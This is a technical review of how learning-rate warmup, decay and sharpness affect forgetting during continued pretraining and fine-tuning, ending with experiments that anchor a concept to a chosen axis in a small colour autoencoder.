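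Studies disagree about how long warmup should last. Kalra and Barkeshli trained image classifiers and small Transformers with many combinations of target learning rate and warmup length. Performance depended mainly on the target rate, and a longer warmup helped mostly by making higher targets trainable. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, found that warmup length had a larger effect in language models of 60 to 350 million weights. Their best runs of 128,000 steps spent 23 to 39 percent of training in warmup, compared with one percent in NVIDIA's Nemotron run. At high peak rates, a longer warmup gave a worse loss than a shorter one at first and a better loss later, even after both warmups had ended.

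Their explanation uses a loss with fixed curvature. In a direction with curvature h, one step multiplies the remaining loss by (1 − ηh)². At ηh = 1.99 the factor is 0.98, so training is stable but each step removes only 2 percent of the loss. Halfway through warmup, ηh is 0.995 and a single step removes nearly all of it, though the lower learning rate slows progress in flat directions. In this account, warmup can help even if the weights never move to a flatter region, so a benefit from warmup is not by itself evidence that the weights changed basin.

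### Does the early rate fix the later outcome?

Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, argued that the early learning rate influences the rest of training. In their account, sharpness rises until it reaches a limit set by the learning rate, which they call the break-even point, and cannot rise much further afterwards. In a small convolutional network they trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, sharpness peaked at 26 with a learning rate of 0.1 and at 211 with a rate of 0.01, close to the theoretical limits of 20 and 200. The peak came early, when the network classified about 60 percent of the training images correctly.

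These numbers are better evidence for the stability limit than for a lasting influence of the early phase. Each network in this comparison kept its own learning rate, so the limit still applied later in training, and sharpness tends to rise again once the rate decays. Newer evidence from language models has a similar problem. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 60 million weights at different peak rates, then fine-tuned them on code. Models with higher peaks forgot less of their pretraining at the same fine-tuning loss, even where the higher peak had made the base model worse. But raising the peak of a cosine schedule raises the rate throughout the run, so the benefit may not come from the early steps.

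Copying a run partway through gives a cleaner test of when the outcome becomes fixed. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with the images in a different random order and with different random alterations. They then tested networks on the straight line between the two final sets of weights W₁ and W₂:

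αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, for α from 0 to 1

If the error stays within two percentage points of the copies' average along the whole line, the copies count as being in the same region. When the copies separated at the very start, the error on the line rose to the level of random guessing in all but the smallest network. Copies made later ended up together, and the point at which this began varied with the network:

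| Network | Data | Share of training before copies stay together |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

Late copies have less time to drift apart, which could produce this pattern on its own. To check this, Frankle and colleagues reset the learning-rate schedule to its beginning after copying the two CIFAR-10 networks and trained the copies for a full-length run. The results were indistinguishable from the original ones. Returning to the high early rate did not make these copies end up in separate regions, which suggests that re-warming need not do so either. *Model Merging* (2026) describes how the finding became part of the basis for combining trained networks by averaging their weights.

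Both copies in the table trained on the same task, so a new objective may still push the weights out of the valley where the network has settled. The test also tracks only classification error, and other abilities have their own landscapes. The table therefore doesn't establish a deadline for imposing structure, even though a regularizer that selects a valley has to act before the network settles in one.

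### Raising the rate again

Continued pretraining, in which developers train a base model on more text, usually starts with a new warmup. Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, studied this re-warming in a model with 410 million weights, first trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mixed text collection, and then on another collection, SlimPajama. Warming up over 0, 0.5, 1 or 2 percent of the new data made no lasting difference, although starting directly at the peak learning rate caused a brief spike in the loss. A higher peak lowered the loss on the new text but raised it on the old.

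Some of the damage comes from the higher learning rate alone. When Gupta and colleagues re-warmed the model on the Pile itself, the Pile loss still rose. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) found that returning a similar model to its original peak rate raised the Pile loss by up to 0.1 when training continued on the Pile and by up to 0.35 when it continued on SlimPajama. At twice that peak, the figures were 0.2 and 0.45. If the effects of the higher rate and the new data simply add up, the rate accounts for between a quarter and a half of the initial damage.

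Neither study saw a quick recovery on the Pile. However, Ibrahim and colleagues' curves cover only the first 100 billion of 300 billion tokens, when the cosine schedule still kept the learning rate above three quarters of its peak, so some of the excess loss may have come from the bouncing between hillsides that a later decay removes. Gupta and colleagues found that the losses on the two collections rose and fell together linearly. They suggest that the model climbs out of a minimum during warmup and moves back towards the same one as the learning rate falls.

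After a switch to new data, models did not regain most of the performance they lost on the old data unless the developers replayed old text. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained models only on the new data, so one can calculate how much of the original model's advantage on the Pile remained after the full second stage of training.

| Model and new data | Pile loss before | Pile loss after | Trained only on new data | Advantage kept |
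|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405 million weights, SlimPajama | 2.17 | 2.44 | 2.51 | 21% |
| Same, 5% replay | 2.17 | 2.23 | 2.51 | 82% |
| 10 billion weights, SlimPajama | 1.75 | 1.98 | 2.08 | 30% |
| Same, 5% replay | 1.75 | 1.79 | 2.08 | 88% |
| 405 million weights, German text | 2.17 | 3.56 | 3.97 | 23% |
| Same, 25% replay | 2.17 | 2.33 | 3.97 | 91% |

Replay retrains the model on the old material as well as protecting what it learned, so the high percentages don't show that the original learning lasted. A constant low learning rate also limited the damage, but when the model was trained on German text, it learned German less well than it did with re-warming.

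Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, separated the two causes with a formula. They start from the loss the model would have had with the same schedule and no change of data, and add a term for the new data:

ΔL = B · (1 − (1 + E·S)^(−β))

S is the sum of the learning rates since the switch, and B, E and β are fitted constants. S serves as time, as in the one-weight model, but here the erosion follows a power law and levels off at B. In models of up to 1.7 billion weights, the term hardly depended on model size or on how long pretraining had lasted before the switch. Longer pretraining therefore did not protect the old learning, but it did affect whether the loss on old text could recover. After short pretraining, or with similar new data, this loss rose and then fell, sometimes below its starting value. When long pretraining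 was followed by sufficiently different data, the loss never returned to that value.

Developers can avoid re-warming by never letting the learning rate fall far. Ibrahim and colleagues proposed holding it constant across datasets and decaying it only in a copy of the model meant for release. *Anytime Pretraining* (2026) found that such schedules consistently beat repeated cosine cycles in continued pretraining. In image experiments without replay, *Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025) found markedly less forgetting when the constant rate was a third as high, so forgetting depends on the level of the rate as well as on re-warming. Recent practice has moved in this direction. *Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting existing frontier models, describes a stable rate followed by a linear decay over the last 20 percent of the new training. The models still lost some of their ability to handle long documents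 during continued pretraining, but further training restored it.

Another option is to put the new material into the decay phase of the original run. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that this made the target data 2.8 to 9.9 times as efficient as in ordinary fine-tuning, and suggests that the gain comes from not resetting the optimizer or re-warming the learning rate. This result concerns how well a model learns the new material and provides little evidence about how long the model retains it.

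### Testing imposed structure across warmup

These experiments measured loss, accuracy, sharpness or general abilities, and none of them imposed an internal property and then checked it before and after a warmup. The closest evidence concerns internal representations that arose without being imposed. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about a billion weights on assistant dialogues at different learning rates and measured the angle between the main directions of the activations before and after. Most of the rotation happened in the first steps. For the same fine-tuning loss, higher rates rotated the representations more. Along a single update, the rotation grew in proportion to the step length while the improvement in loss tapered off, so a few long steps rotate the representations more than many short ones that improve the loss equally. A concept assigned to a fixed axis would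 seem vulnerable to this rotation, but a regularizer might also have placed it where fine-tuning gradients are weak.

A direct test could start with a language model that has one concept on a reserved axis and a trained habit of refusing harmful requests, plus a twin trained without either. Researchers would remove the pressure that imposed these properties and continue training on the same text as before, so that a change of data could not affect the result. They would keep one copy at a learning rate of 0.00003, raise the rate slowly to 0.0003 for a second, and raise it to 0.0003 in a single step for a third. They would compare the copies at equal summed learning rates, so the first would train for about ten times as many steps. They would then decay the learning rates of all the copies to the same final value.

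The researchers would apply the original probe, unchanged, and measure the attack success rate at the peak and again after the decay. They would also count how many examples each copy needs to relearn the behaviour, compared with the twin. If the properties only drift, as in the one-weight model, all three copies should lose about the same amount. Greater damage after the sudden jump would suggest that the instability itself contributes. If a property vanished at the peak and returned after the decay without retraining, the high rate would have displaced it without erasing it. To test whether the original warmup also matters, the researchers would repeat the experiment with structure imposed from the first step and with structure imposed only after that warmup.

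## Learning-rate decay, sharpness and forgetting

Lowering the learning rate at the end of pretraining usually improves a model immediately, so nearly all developers do it. But it can also leave the weights where later training does more damage.

### The curvature formula

Let θ be the weights after pretraining and Δ the change that fine-tuning makes to them. For a small change, the pretraining loss L afterwards is approximately

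L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

where H is the Hessian. After long pretraining the gradient ∇L is small, so Watts and colleagues drop the middle term. Let ‖Δ‖ be the distance moved and κ = ΔᵀHΔ / ‖Δ‖² the curvature in the direction of the move. Then

rise in the old loss ≈ ½ · ‖Δ‖² · κ

If fine-tuning moves the weights a distance of 0.2 in a direction with curvature 5, the old loss rises by ½ × 0.2² × 5 = 0.1. If the curvature is 20, the same move raises the loss by 0.4. To keep the rise at 0.1, fine-tuning could move the weights only half as far.

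Sharpness is the curvature in the steepest direction, so it only sets an upper limit on κ, the curvature in this formula. If a model has a curvature of 20 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a move of 0.2 raises the loss by 0.4 in the steep direction and by 0.002 in the flat one. A sharp model may therefore forget little if fine-tuning avoids its steep directions.

Fine-tuning may also move the weights too far for a quadratic approximation to be accurate. Watts and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning models with 60 million weights on code. The formula usually overestimated the damage. It was close at low fine-tuning learning rates, but less accurate at high rates and after longer pretraining. It therefore works better as a rough upper bound than as a prediction.

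### Why sharpness rises when the learning rate falls

Gradient descent can't settle where the curvature exceeds 2/η, so lowering the learning rate η lets it settle where the curvature is higher. Lowering η from 0.4 to 0.1 raises the limit from 5 to 20, the fourfold increase in the example. A higher limit doesn't itself make the network sharper, but networks tend to grow sharper until they reach the limit, so raising it often lets sharpness increase.

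Yano and colleagues provide the most direct evidence in language models. They pretrained models with one billion weights on the same data, with and without learning-rate decay, and estimated the trace of the Hessian (the sum of the curvatures in all directions) every 4,000 steps. Under cosine and linear schedules, the trace rose steadily as the learning rate fell. Under a schedule with a stable phase, it rose during the decay. All the decayed models ended with a trace about two to three times as high as that of the model whose rate stayed constant.

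Rofin and colleagues studied public checkpoints of five language models. Computing the Hessian would have required too much compute, so they added a little random noise to the weights and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In a model with 14 million weights, this measure closely followed the true sharpness. In the open model SmolLM3 (three billion weights) and in Apertus (eight billion), it stayed level while the learning rate was constant and climbed steeply once the rate began to fall.

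However, Rofin and colleagues could not reproduce this rise in an experiment of their own. They continued SmolLM3's pretraining from a late checkpoint for 2,000 steps, once at a constant rate and once with a decay to zero over the last 1,000. Sharpness was similar in both runs and, if anything, fell slightly. They suspect that the run was too short or that their replacement for the original data mixture disturbed training. The first explanation is plausible, since the decay phase in Yano and colleagues' comparable schedule lasted about 20,000 steps. Still, Rofin and colleagues state that they can't claim a causal connection between decay and sharpness. Their evidence from SmolLM3 and Apertus is that the rise coincided with decay, and developers often change the data mixture when decay begins. The comparison by Yano and colleagues avoids this confound, but its sharpness measurements cover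 only the smaller model.

### Catastrophic overtraining

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports cases in which longer pretraining improved the base model but made the assistant fine-tuned from it worse, an effect the paper names catastrophic overtraining. This could happen if pretraining makes a model more fragile as well as more capable.

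They fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on a set of assistant dialogues called Anthropic-HH, choosing the best learning rate for each checkpoint separately. The base model improved throughout pretraining, but after fine-tuning, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 percent lower on following instructions than the one from 2.3 trillion, and about 2 percent lower on reasoning questions. It was roughly as good as the checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of pretraining had no net benefit for the fine-tuned model.

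The larger OLMo-7B showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. At that point it had been trained on only about 430 tokens per weight, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so this doesn't show that larger models avoid the decline.

All the OLMo-1B checkpoints came from one run, so the later ones also had lower learning rates. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained models with 15 to 90 million weights from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, decaying the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added the same amount of random noise to the weights of each model. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its loss. With more pretraining, the loss after adding noise first fell, because the gains from pretraining outweighed this growing sensitivity, and then rose once they no longer did.

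Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. A lower rate reduced the damage but could keep the model from learning the new task well. Even when Springer and colleagues chose the best rate for the new task, very long pretraining led to a worse pretraining loss after fine-tuning on mathematics, code and two of the classification datasets. In two classification tasks, performance on the new task eventually declined too.

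Their theoretical explanation uses a two-layer linear network, which learns strong features before weak ones. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². But the weights that carry this feature also amplify noise, which costs cσ, where c depends on the amount of noise and the size of the network. The net effect on the loss after adding noise is

cσ − σ²

With c = 1, learning a feature of strength 3 lowers that loss by 6, but learning one of strength 0.5 raises it by 0.25. The network learns weak features last, so beyond some point each new feature improves the original but worsens the noisy copy. Fine-tuning has a similar effect in this theory. It can distort only the features that the network has learned, because the others stay at zero.

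### The fine-tuning rate

The learning rate during fine-tuning also affects forgetting. In the experiment where higher rates rotated the internal representations further, Rofin and colleagues measured forgetting as the drop in average accuracy on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. Accuracy fell in all the models, and among models with equal loss on the fine-tuning data, it fell further in those fine-tuned at higher rates.

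These runs used Anthropic-HH and a constant learning rate after a short warmup, so a difference in decay can't explain the result. On Tülu 3, another instruction dataset, accuracy fell quickly at first and then stayed roughly level. To check their measure of rotation, Rofin and colleagues also tracked the features found by sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into more interpretable parts. In Gemma 3, the change in these features correlated almost perfectly with the rotation.

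They argue that larger weight updates can't trivially explain the extra forgetting, because all the models reached the same fine-tuning loss. But two models can reach the same loss at different distances from their starting points. If high learning rates move the weights further in directions that barely improve performance on the new task, the curvature formula already predicts more forgetting.

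Sharpness had much the same effect as the learning rate. When Rofin and colleagues kept the fine-tuning learning rate fixed and started from later, sharper checkpoints, each step overshot more and rotated the representations further. In the one-weight valley, quadrupling the curvature has the same effect on a step as quadrupling the learning rate.

The learning rate had the same effect in a diagonal network, a simple model with 100 effective weights, each the product of two trained numbers, u and v. At the start of fine-tuning, one block of these weights is nonzero and represents what the model learned in pretraining. The new task needs another block, which partly overlaps with the first. There are fewer examples than weights, so many solutions fit the examples perfectly. Small steps led to a solution close to the pretrained weights. Large steps removed much of the pretrained block that the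 new task did not need. Of two runs with the same step size, the one that spent more time in sharp regions forgot more.

The update rule suggests why the size of the steps matters here. Let s be the slope of the loss with respect to the product uv. One step subtracts ηsv from u and ηsu from v, which gives

new (u² − v²) = (1 − η²s²) · old (u² − v²)

Without weight decay, this difference stays constant when steps are infinitely small, as in the similar model by Jacobs and colleagues, but finite steps shrink it. For the same slopes and summed learning rate, a tenfold higher rate shrinks it about ten times as fast. A small difference favours solutions with few large entries, so pretrained weights that the new task doesn't use are more likely to disappear.

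### Decay or the number of tokens?

Rofin and colleagues then fine-tuned SmolLM3 for 500 steps from each of many points in its pretraining. Forgetting and rotation changed little throughout the stable phase, which lasted millions of steps. Both rose sharply when the pretraining learning rate began to fall, though forgetting did so mainly at high fine-tuning learning rates. Rofin and colleagues conclude that learning-rate decay, and not just the number of tokens, drives catastrophic overtraining.

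In the small models trained by Springer and colleagues, the learning rate always fell to zero, yet sensitivity kept growing with the number of tokens, so a lower final rate can't be the whole explanation. But these runs don't fully isolate the effect of the number of tokens, because a longer cosine schedule also includes more steps at low learning rates, which gives sharpness more time to rise. The two sets of results are consistent if sharpness grows slowly or not at all at a constant high rate, and grows with further training once the rate is low. No experiment has yet varied the number of tokens and the length of the decay independently across a wide range.

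The base model doesn't determine the damage by itself, because the transition to fine-tuning matters too. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints with a mixture of the old and new objectives:

(1 − α) · pretraining loss + α · fine-tuning loss

At the start of fine-tuning, α, the weight on the new objective, rose gradually from 0 to 1, after which only the new objective remained. This reduced the damage from overtraining, even though the checkpoints were the same. An abrupt switch makes large updates before the model has adjusted to the new data, and those updates seem to cause some of the damage.

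### Pretraining without decay

If decay makes a model more fragile, omitting decay might help. Yano and colleagues pretrained models with one and eight billion weights on 350 and 500 billion tokens. They compared a constant learning rate after warmup with six schedules that decayed to a tenth of the peak or to zero. They then fine-tuned every model on Tülu 3 data at a range of learning rates and kept the version of each that best followed instructions. The table gives the best result among the six decayed schedules for each measure.

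| Model | Schedule | Pretraining validation loss | Average score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | No decay | 2.431 | 54.4 |
| 1 billion weights | Best with decay | 2.360 | 54.1 |
| 8 billion weights | No decay | 2.119 | 55.0 |
| 8 billion weights | Best with decay | 1.992 | 53.9 |

The models without decay were clearly worse at predicting text but slightly better after fine-tuning. Yano and colleagues found the same reversal after pretraining a small model on 2 trillion tokens, with an advantage of 0.7 points. They found it again when they added midtraining, where keeping the rate constant through both stages beat the best schedule with any decay by 0.8 points for the smaller model and 1.1 for the larger one.

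In the two-stage runs, the average combines instruction following, truthfulness and MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. The eight-billion-parameter model without decay did better than all the decayed ones on the first two, but scored 42.7 on MMLU, compared with 43.7 for the best decayed model. The differences were larger with midtraining, where the average included seven tests. There, the model without decay led by 7.4 points in mathematics but trailed the best decayed results by 5.6 points in instruction following and 6.7 on MMLU. The results therefore support leaving out decay to raise the average score, but don't show that doing so preserves every ability.

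Flatness may not be the only reason for the advantage. Yano and colleagues decayed the learning rate to zero in every fine-tuning run, so even the models pretrained without decay went through it then. In the river-valley picture, that decay would damp the bouncing that had kept their pretraining loss high. Part of the apparent disadvantage of a constant rate might therefore disappear during fine-tuning, whether or not flatness helps.

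Across the seven schedules for the smaller model, with one point per schedule, sharpness and the score after fine-tuning had a correlation of −0.71. Yano and colleagues note that the sample is small. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would still appear about one time in fourteen.

### Training for flatness

Another approach is to keep the decay but make the training seek flatter regions. Watts and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, which tries to minimize the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights:

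minimize over θ: the maximum of L(θ + ε) for ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

At the bottom of a valley with curvature 5, the loss at a distance of 0.2 is 0.1 higher than at the bottom. With curvature 20, it is 0.4 higher. SAM with ρ = 0.2 therefore favors the flatter valley unless the loss at the bottom of the steeper one is more than 0.3 lower. In practice, each step of SAM moves the weights a short way uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. Computing two gradients per step roughly doubles the compute needed for training.

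Watts and colleagues pretrained models with 20 to 150 million weights and fine-tuned them on five datasets, including code, mathematics and music. Because a model can avoid forgetting by learning nothing new, they compared models at equal fine-tuning loss. The largest reported reduction in forgetting, 80 percent, came from a model with 60 million weights, pretrained on 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned on code. Fine-tuning raised its pretraining loss by 0.5 with AdamW, the usual optimizer, and by 0.1 with SAM.

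SAM could have reduced forgetting only because it learned more slowly, which would leave its models in effect less overtrained. Watts and colleagues tested this by comparing base models with the same pretraining loss, and the SAM models still forgot less. They also had lower curvature in the direction of fine-tuning, which suggests that they forgot less because the region was flatter, not because fine-tuning moved them a shorter distance. With both optimizers, this curvature grew with the number of pretraining tokens. But the longest runs had less than a third of the peak learning rate of the shortest ones, which may account for some of the growth.

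Changing the learning-rate schedule had a similar effect without extra compute. Higher peak rates reduced forgetting, as the previous section reported, and so did shorter decays. Decaying over the last 20 percent of training gave the best pretraining loss, but decaying over the last 5 percent, the shortest decay Watts and colleagues tried, gave the least forgetting at equal fine-tuning loss. Using SAM only during the decay phase retained much of its benefit and added about 10 percent to training compute.

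They tested this lower-compute method on OLMo-2-1B, a newer model already trained on 4 trillion tokens. They midtrained two copies on another 50 billion tokens with a falling learning rate, one using AdamW and the other SAM. Before fine-tuning, the AdamW copy averaged 43.2 across ten benchmarks and the SAM copy 42.9. After fine-tuning on MetaMath, a collection of mathematics problems, the SAM copy's benchmark score fell 31 percent less than the AdamW copy's. It fell 22 percent less with another mathematics dataset and 35 percent less with Tülu 3, but SAM did not reduce the drop after fine-tuning on music.

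These figures don't follow the pattern from the small models. In those, SAM helped least on Tülu 3, and music was among the datasets where it helped most. Developers therefore can't easily predict from small experiments which kind of fine-tuning a flatter model will withstand.

Watts and colleagues also reduced the precision of the weights to four bits, a common way to make models cheaper to run. Rounding changes the weights without a new training objective, so it is a fairly clean test of fragility. The SAM copy of OLMo-2-1B lost 40 percent less of its average score than the AdamW copy. But about four fifths of its lead after rounding came from a single mathematics test, on which the AdamW copy fell from 44.0 to 21.6 and the SAM copy from 42.5 to 35.2.

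### Are sharp models plastic or hard to adapt?

Rofin and colleagues call overtrained, sharp models more plastic, meaning more prone to learn new features and forget old ones, while Yano and colleagues call sharp models less adaptable. The two descriptions refer to different measurements, so they don't necessarily conflict.

| Study | How it matched the fine-tuning of different base models | Outcome |
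|---|---|---|
| Rofin and colleagues | Same learning rate and number of steps | Loss of general accuracy and rotation of representations |
| Yano and colleagues | Best rate for each model from a shared range | Average score after fine-tuning |
| Springer and colleagues | Same rate, or best rate for the new task | Performance on the new task and on old ones |
| Watts and colleagues | Same loss on the new task | Rise in pretraining loss or drop in benchmark scores |

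Rofin and colleagues measured how much a given amount of fine-tuning changes a model, while Yano and colleagues measured how good the model is after fine-tuning. A sharp model can change quickly and still end up worse, because some of the changes destroy useful abilities. In the worked example, the same move raises the old loss four times as much in the model with curvature 20 as in the flatter model. The sharper model can therefore move only half as far before the old loss has risen by 0.1.

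Whether this is a real disadvantage depends on the new task's loss. If that loss is also steeper, a smaller change to the weights may be enough to learn the task, and a lower fine-tuning rate removes the problem. Springer and colleagues describe the same condition in terms of learning rates. If the best fine-tuning rate falls quickly enough as pretraining gets longer, both old and new abilities keep improving. If it falls too slowly, old abilities degrade, and if it doesn't fall at all, performance on the new task can decline as well.

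An experiment at one fixed fine-tuning rate can't distinguish these cases. Watts and colleagues could distinguish them because they tried many rates for each model and compared models with matched results on the new task. In most of these comparisons, the flatter models still had an advantage. The word "plasticity" can also cause confusion, since Han and colleagues use it for good performance after fine-tuning, which is close to what Yano and colleagues call adaptability.

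### From general ability to refusals

None of these four studies measured whether a model continued to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic-HH contains dialogues about harmlessness, but the researchers who used it tested instruction following and general knowledge. The closest measure is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Yano and colleagues found that the model without decay scored highest in four of six settings and below the best alternative in the other two. This is weak evidence about truthfulness and even weaker evidence about refusals.

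The curvature formula must also include its middle term, the gradient term, when L measures a safety behaviour such as refusing. At the end of pretraining, the gradient of the pretraining loss is small because training has been minimizing that loss. But safety is usually one of several goals in post-training. If training balances a safety loss against a helpfulness loss, it can stop where the two gradients cancel, though neither is zero. Later fine-tuning for helpfulness alone would then increase the safety loss from the first step.

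Suppose the safety loss has a slope of 0.5 and a curvature of 5 in the direction of fine-tuning. A move of 0.02 in that direction adds 0.01 to the loss through the slope and only 0.001 through the curvature. The two contributions become equal at a distance of 0.2. For short moves, reducing the curvature would therefore hardly protect the model's refusals.

The timing also differs, because most developers teach refusals after pretraining. The decay at the end of pretraining therefore can't directly sharpen refusals, which the model hasn't learned yet. It may still affect how the model learns them in post-training, but their curvature also depends on the learning rates and data used there. Watts and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning or preference training, which many developers use to teach refusals.

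The findings apply more directly to safety material that the model reads during pretraining, because the pretraining loss covers those documents too. But a large change in their loss may barely affect the average. If safety documents make up 0.1 percent of the text, their loss could rise by one point while the average rises by only 0.001. Flatness also isn't specific to what developers want to keep. A base model that retains more of its pretraining may also retain its tendency to continue harmful text, which safety training is meant to change.

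## Giving internal representations a chosen layout

Developers who care about a particular concept can try to decide in advance where the network will represent it. Researchers usually search a finished model for directions that correspond to the concept instead, and they can't be sure they have found them all. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a post by the developers of one method for choosing the location, argues for reserving a place during training. Only a small share of the concepts in a large model matter for safety, so training could still arrange the others freely.

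### Anchoring a colour

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, tried this in a very small autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. The input is a colour, given as amounts of red, green and blue between 0 and 1, and the middle layer turns it into a list z of four or five numbers. Fraser and Wielopolski shaped this layer in three steps.

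They first divide z by its own length:

ẑ = z / ‖z‖

This puts every colour on a sphere of radius 1, where only direction carries information.

They then push colours apart, because otherwise many of them would crowd into one small region. For each pair of colours in a batch, the loss includes

(ẑᵢ · ẑⱼ)¹⁰⁰

The dot product of two points on the sphere is the cosine of the angle between them, and the high power makes the term significant only when that angle is small. The penalty is about 0.38 for two colours 8 degrees apart, but only about 0.00002 at 26 degrees.

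Finally, an anchor term pulls red towards a fixed direction v, here the first axis:

1 − ẑ · v

The term is 0 when a colour lies on the anchor, 1 when it is at a right angle to it, and 2 when it is on the opposite side. It applies only to examples labelled "red". For a concept that needs more than one direction, such as hue, a variant penalizes the squares of all coordinates outside a chosen set of axes.

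The labels were rare and deliberately unreliable. Pure red received the label 8 percent of the time, and an orange with half as much green as red received it about 0.8 percent of the time. A run of 1,500 steps contained about 83 labelled examples among 96,064 (0.09 percent), or roughly one every 18 steps. That percentage understates the labelling effort, because the run kept drawing from the same 512 colours.

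The strengths of these terms changed during training. In the simpler version, the anchor was strongest midway and then weakened, while the separation term started low and faded to almost nothing in the second half. Fraser and Wielopolski found no constant strengths that worked well. In *Experiment 1.7*, a notebook from an earlier stage of the project, a constant anchor strong enough to bring pure red to its target also pulled nearby colours along, and a weaker one left red short of the target.

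### Suppressing and deleting red

Fraser and Wielopolski then tried to remove red in two ways. While the network is running, suppression subtracts the part of ẑ that points towards the anchor, and it can be switched off. Deletion permanently sets all weights into and out of the first axis to zero. The table shows how much each method raised the mean squared error of the rebuilt colours from 0.00.

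| Version and intervention | Red | Cyan | Lime, purple, black, grey, white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor only, suppression | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Anchor only, deletion | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Anchor and repulsion, suppression | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Anchor and repulsion, deletion | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The errors for red are close to those expected from a network that had lost the colour. Such a network would have an error of 0.25 if it answered with middle grey, which is off by 0.5 in each of the three channels, and an average error of one third if it answered with a random colour.

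Deletion also destroyed cyan in the anchor-only version because nothing in the loss had kept cyan, the opposite of red, from settling at the negative end of the same axis. The second version therefore adds loss terms that need no labels and push all colours off the axis and away from its negative end. These terms dominate early in training to clear the axis, and the anchor then pulls red onto it.

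The table shows the best of 60 runs for each version. Across all runs, similarity to red explained 95 percent of the variation in error after suppression, with a standard deviation of 2 points. After deletion, it explained 86 percent, with a standard deviation of 15 points, so clean deletion depended a good deal on the random starting weights.

The second version also offers some evidence that imposed structure can persist. The term that cleared the axis faded to near zero at step 750, halfway through the run, while the learning rate was near its peak. Cyan was still off the axis at the end of training in the selected model. But the anchor was still active, and the task hadn't changed. The other colours had four more dimensions, so reconstruction probably put little pressure on them to return to the axis. This resembles the flat direction in the one-weight model, where structure erodes slowly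 because nothing pulls against it. Fraser and Wielopolski did not then train the network on another task. They caution that deletion may leave traces in the remaining weights that would help someone restore the concept.

### Attempts that failed

The method grew out of less successful experiments with a similar autoencoder. At first the researchers trained the network in phases, starting with only six colours (red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta), then adding all vivid hues, and finally every level of brightness and saturation. The six colours were supposed to form a wheel, which a regularizer would then hold in place while the other colours filled the gaps.

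In about a quarter of the runs the colours settled in the wrong order around the wheel. The later phases didn't correct the order and left the layout badly distorted. Even in good runs, new colours distorted the layout unless they were introduced with a low weight or a low learning rate.

The researchers then trained on all colours from the start and used labels to decide which colours each regularizer affected. According to *Experiment 1.7*, the disordered layout never appeared again. On/off labels assigned at random worked as well as graded ones. These observations are informal, because the notebook gives the 25 percent figure with a question mark and doesn't report how many runs it compares.

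The researchers hypothesise that the six-colour phase fell in a critical period, when the network formed strong connections that suited six points and were hard to change once the other colours arrived. Fraser and Wielopolski also give critical periods as a reason to impose structure early rather than after training. A simpler explanation, given in the notebook, is that six points don't contain enough information to determine a good layout. With black, white and grey in the data, any step towards a crumpled arrangement immediately raises the reconstruction error.

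The two explanations are compatible, since too little data could cause the bad layout and a critical period could preserve it. Testing for a critical period would require varying the length of the six-colour phase and then giving every network the same amount of full training, as in the experiments with blurred images. The researchers did not do this. An early phase on simpler data isn't always harmful, since starting with a simpler table did no lasting damage in the matrix-completion experiments with linear networks.

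Another problem came from two regularizers that worked against each other. These early networks did not divide z by its length. A penalty, (‖z‖ − 1)², encouraged a length of 1, and a spreading term, which grew as one over the squared distance between two points, pushed them apart in straight lines. Points on a sphere can always get further apart by leaving it. Suppose there are only two points, on opposite sides of the centre at a distance r, and both terms have equal weight. The loss is

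2(r − 1)² + 1/(2r)²

and its minimum is at about r = 1.1, so neither term gets what it asks for. The spreading term also explodes at short range, since two points 0.01 apart contribute 10,000. With just six colours, the total loss climbed from around 1 to nearly 10,000.

The researchers fixed this by making the spreading term depend on the angle between points, using the tenth power of the cosine. Moving a point outwards doesn't change its angle to the others, so the new term no longer opposed the length penalty, and both could stay on throughout training. The later method replaced the length penalty with exact division, so there was no penalty for the spreading term to oppose.

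The researchers also expected gradual changes in regularizer strength to work better than sudden ones, and tested this with two matching schedules, one smooth and one stepped. The stepped schedule produced spikes in the loss at each change, although a short learning-rate warmup kept them small. The smooth schedule avoided the spikes but had a more irregular layout partway through, particularly near pink. By the end the two layouts were almost the same. The layout evidently withstood several drops and rises in the learning rate, but the regularizers were active and could repair any damage.

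### Attention to grammatical neighbours

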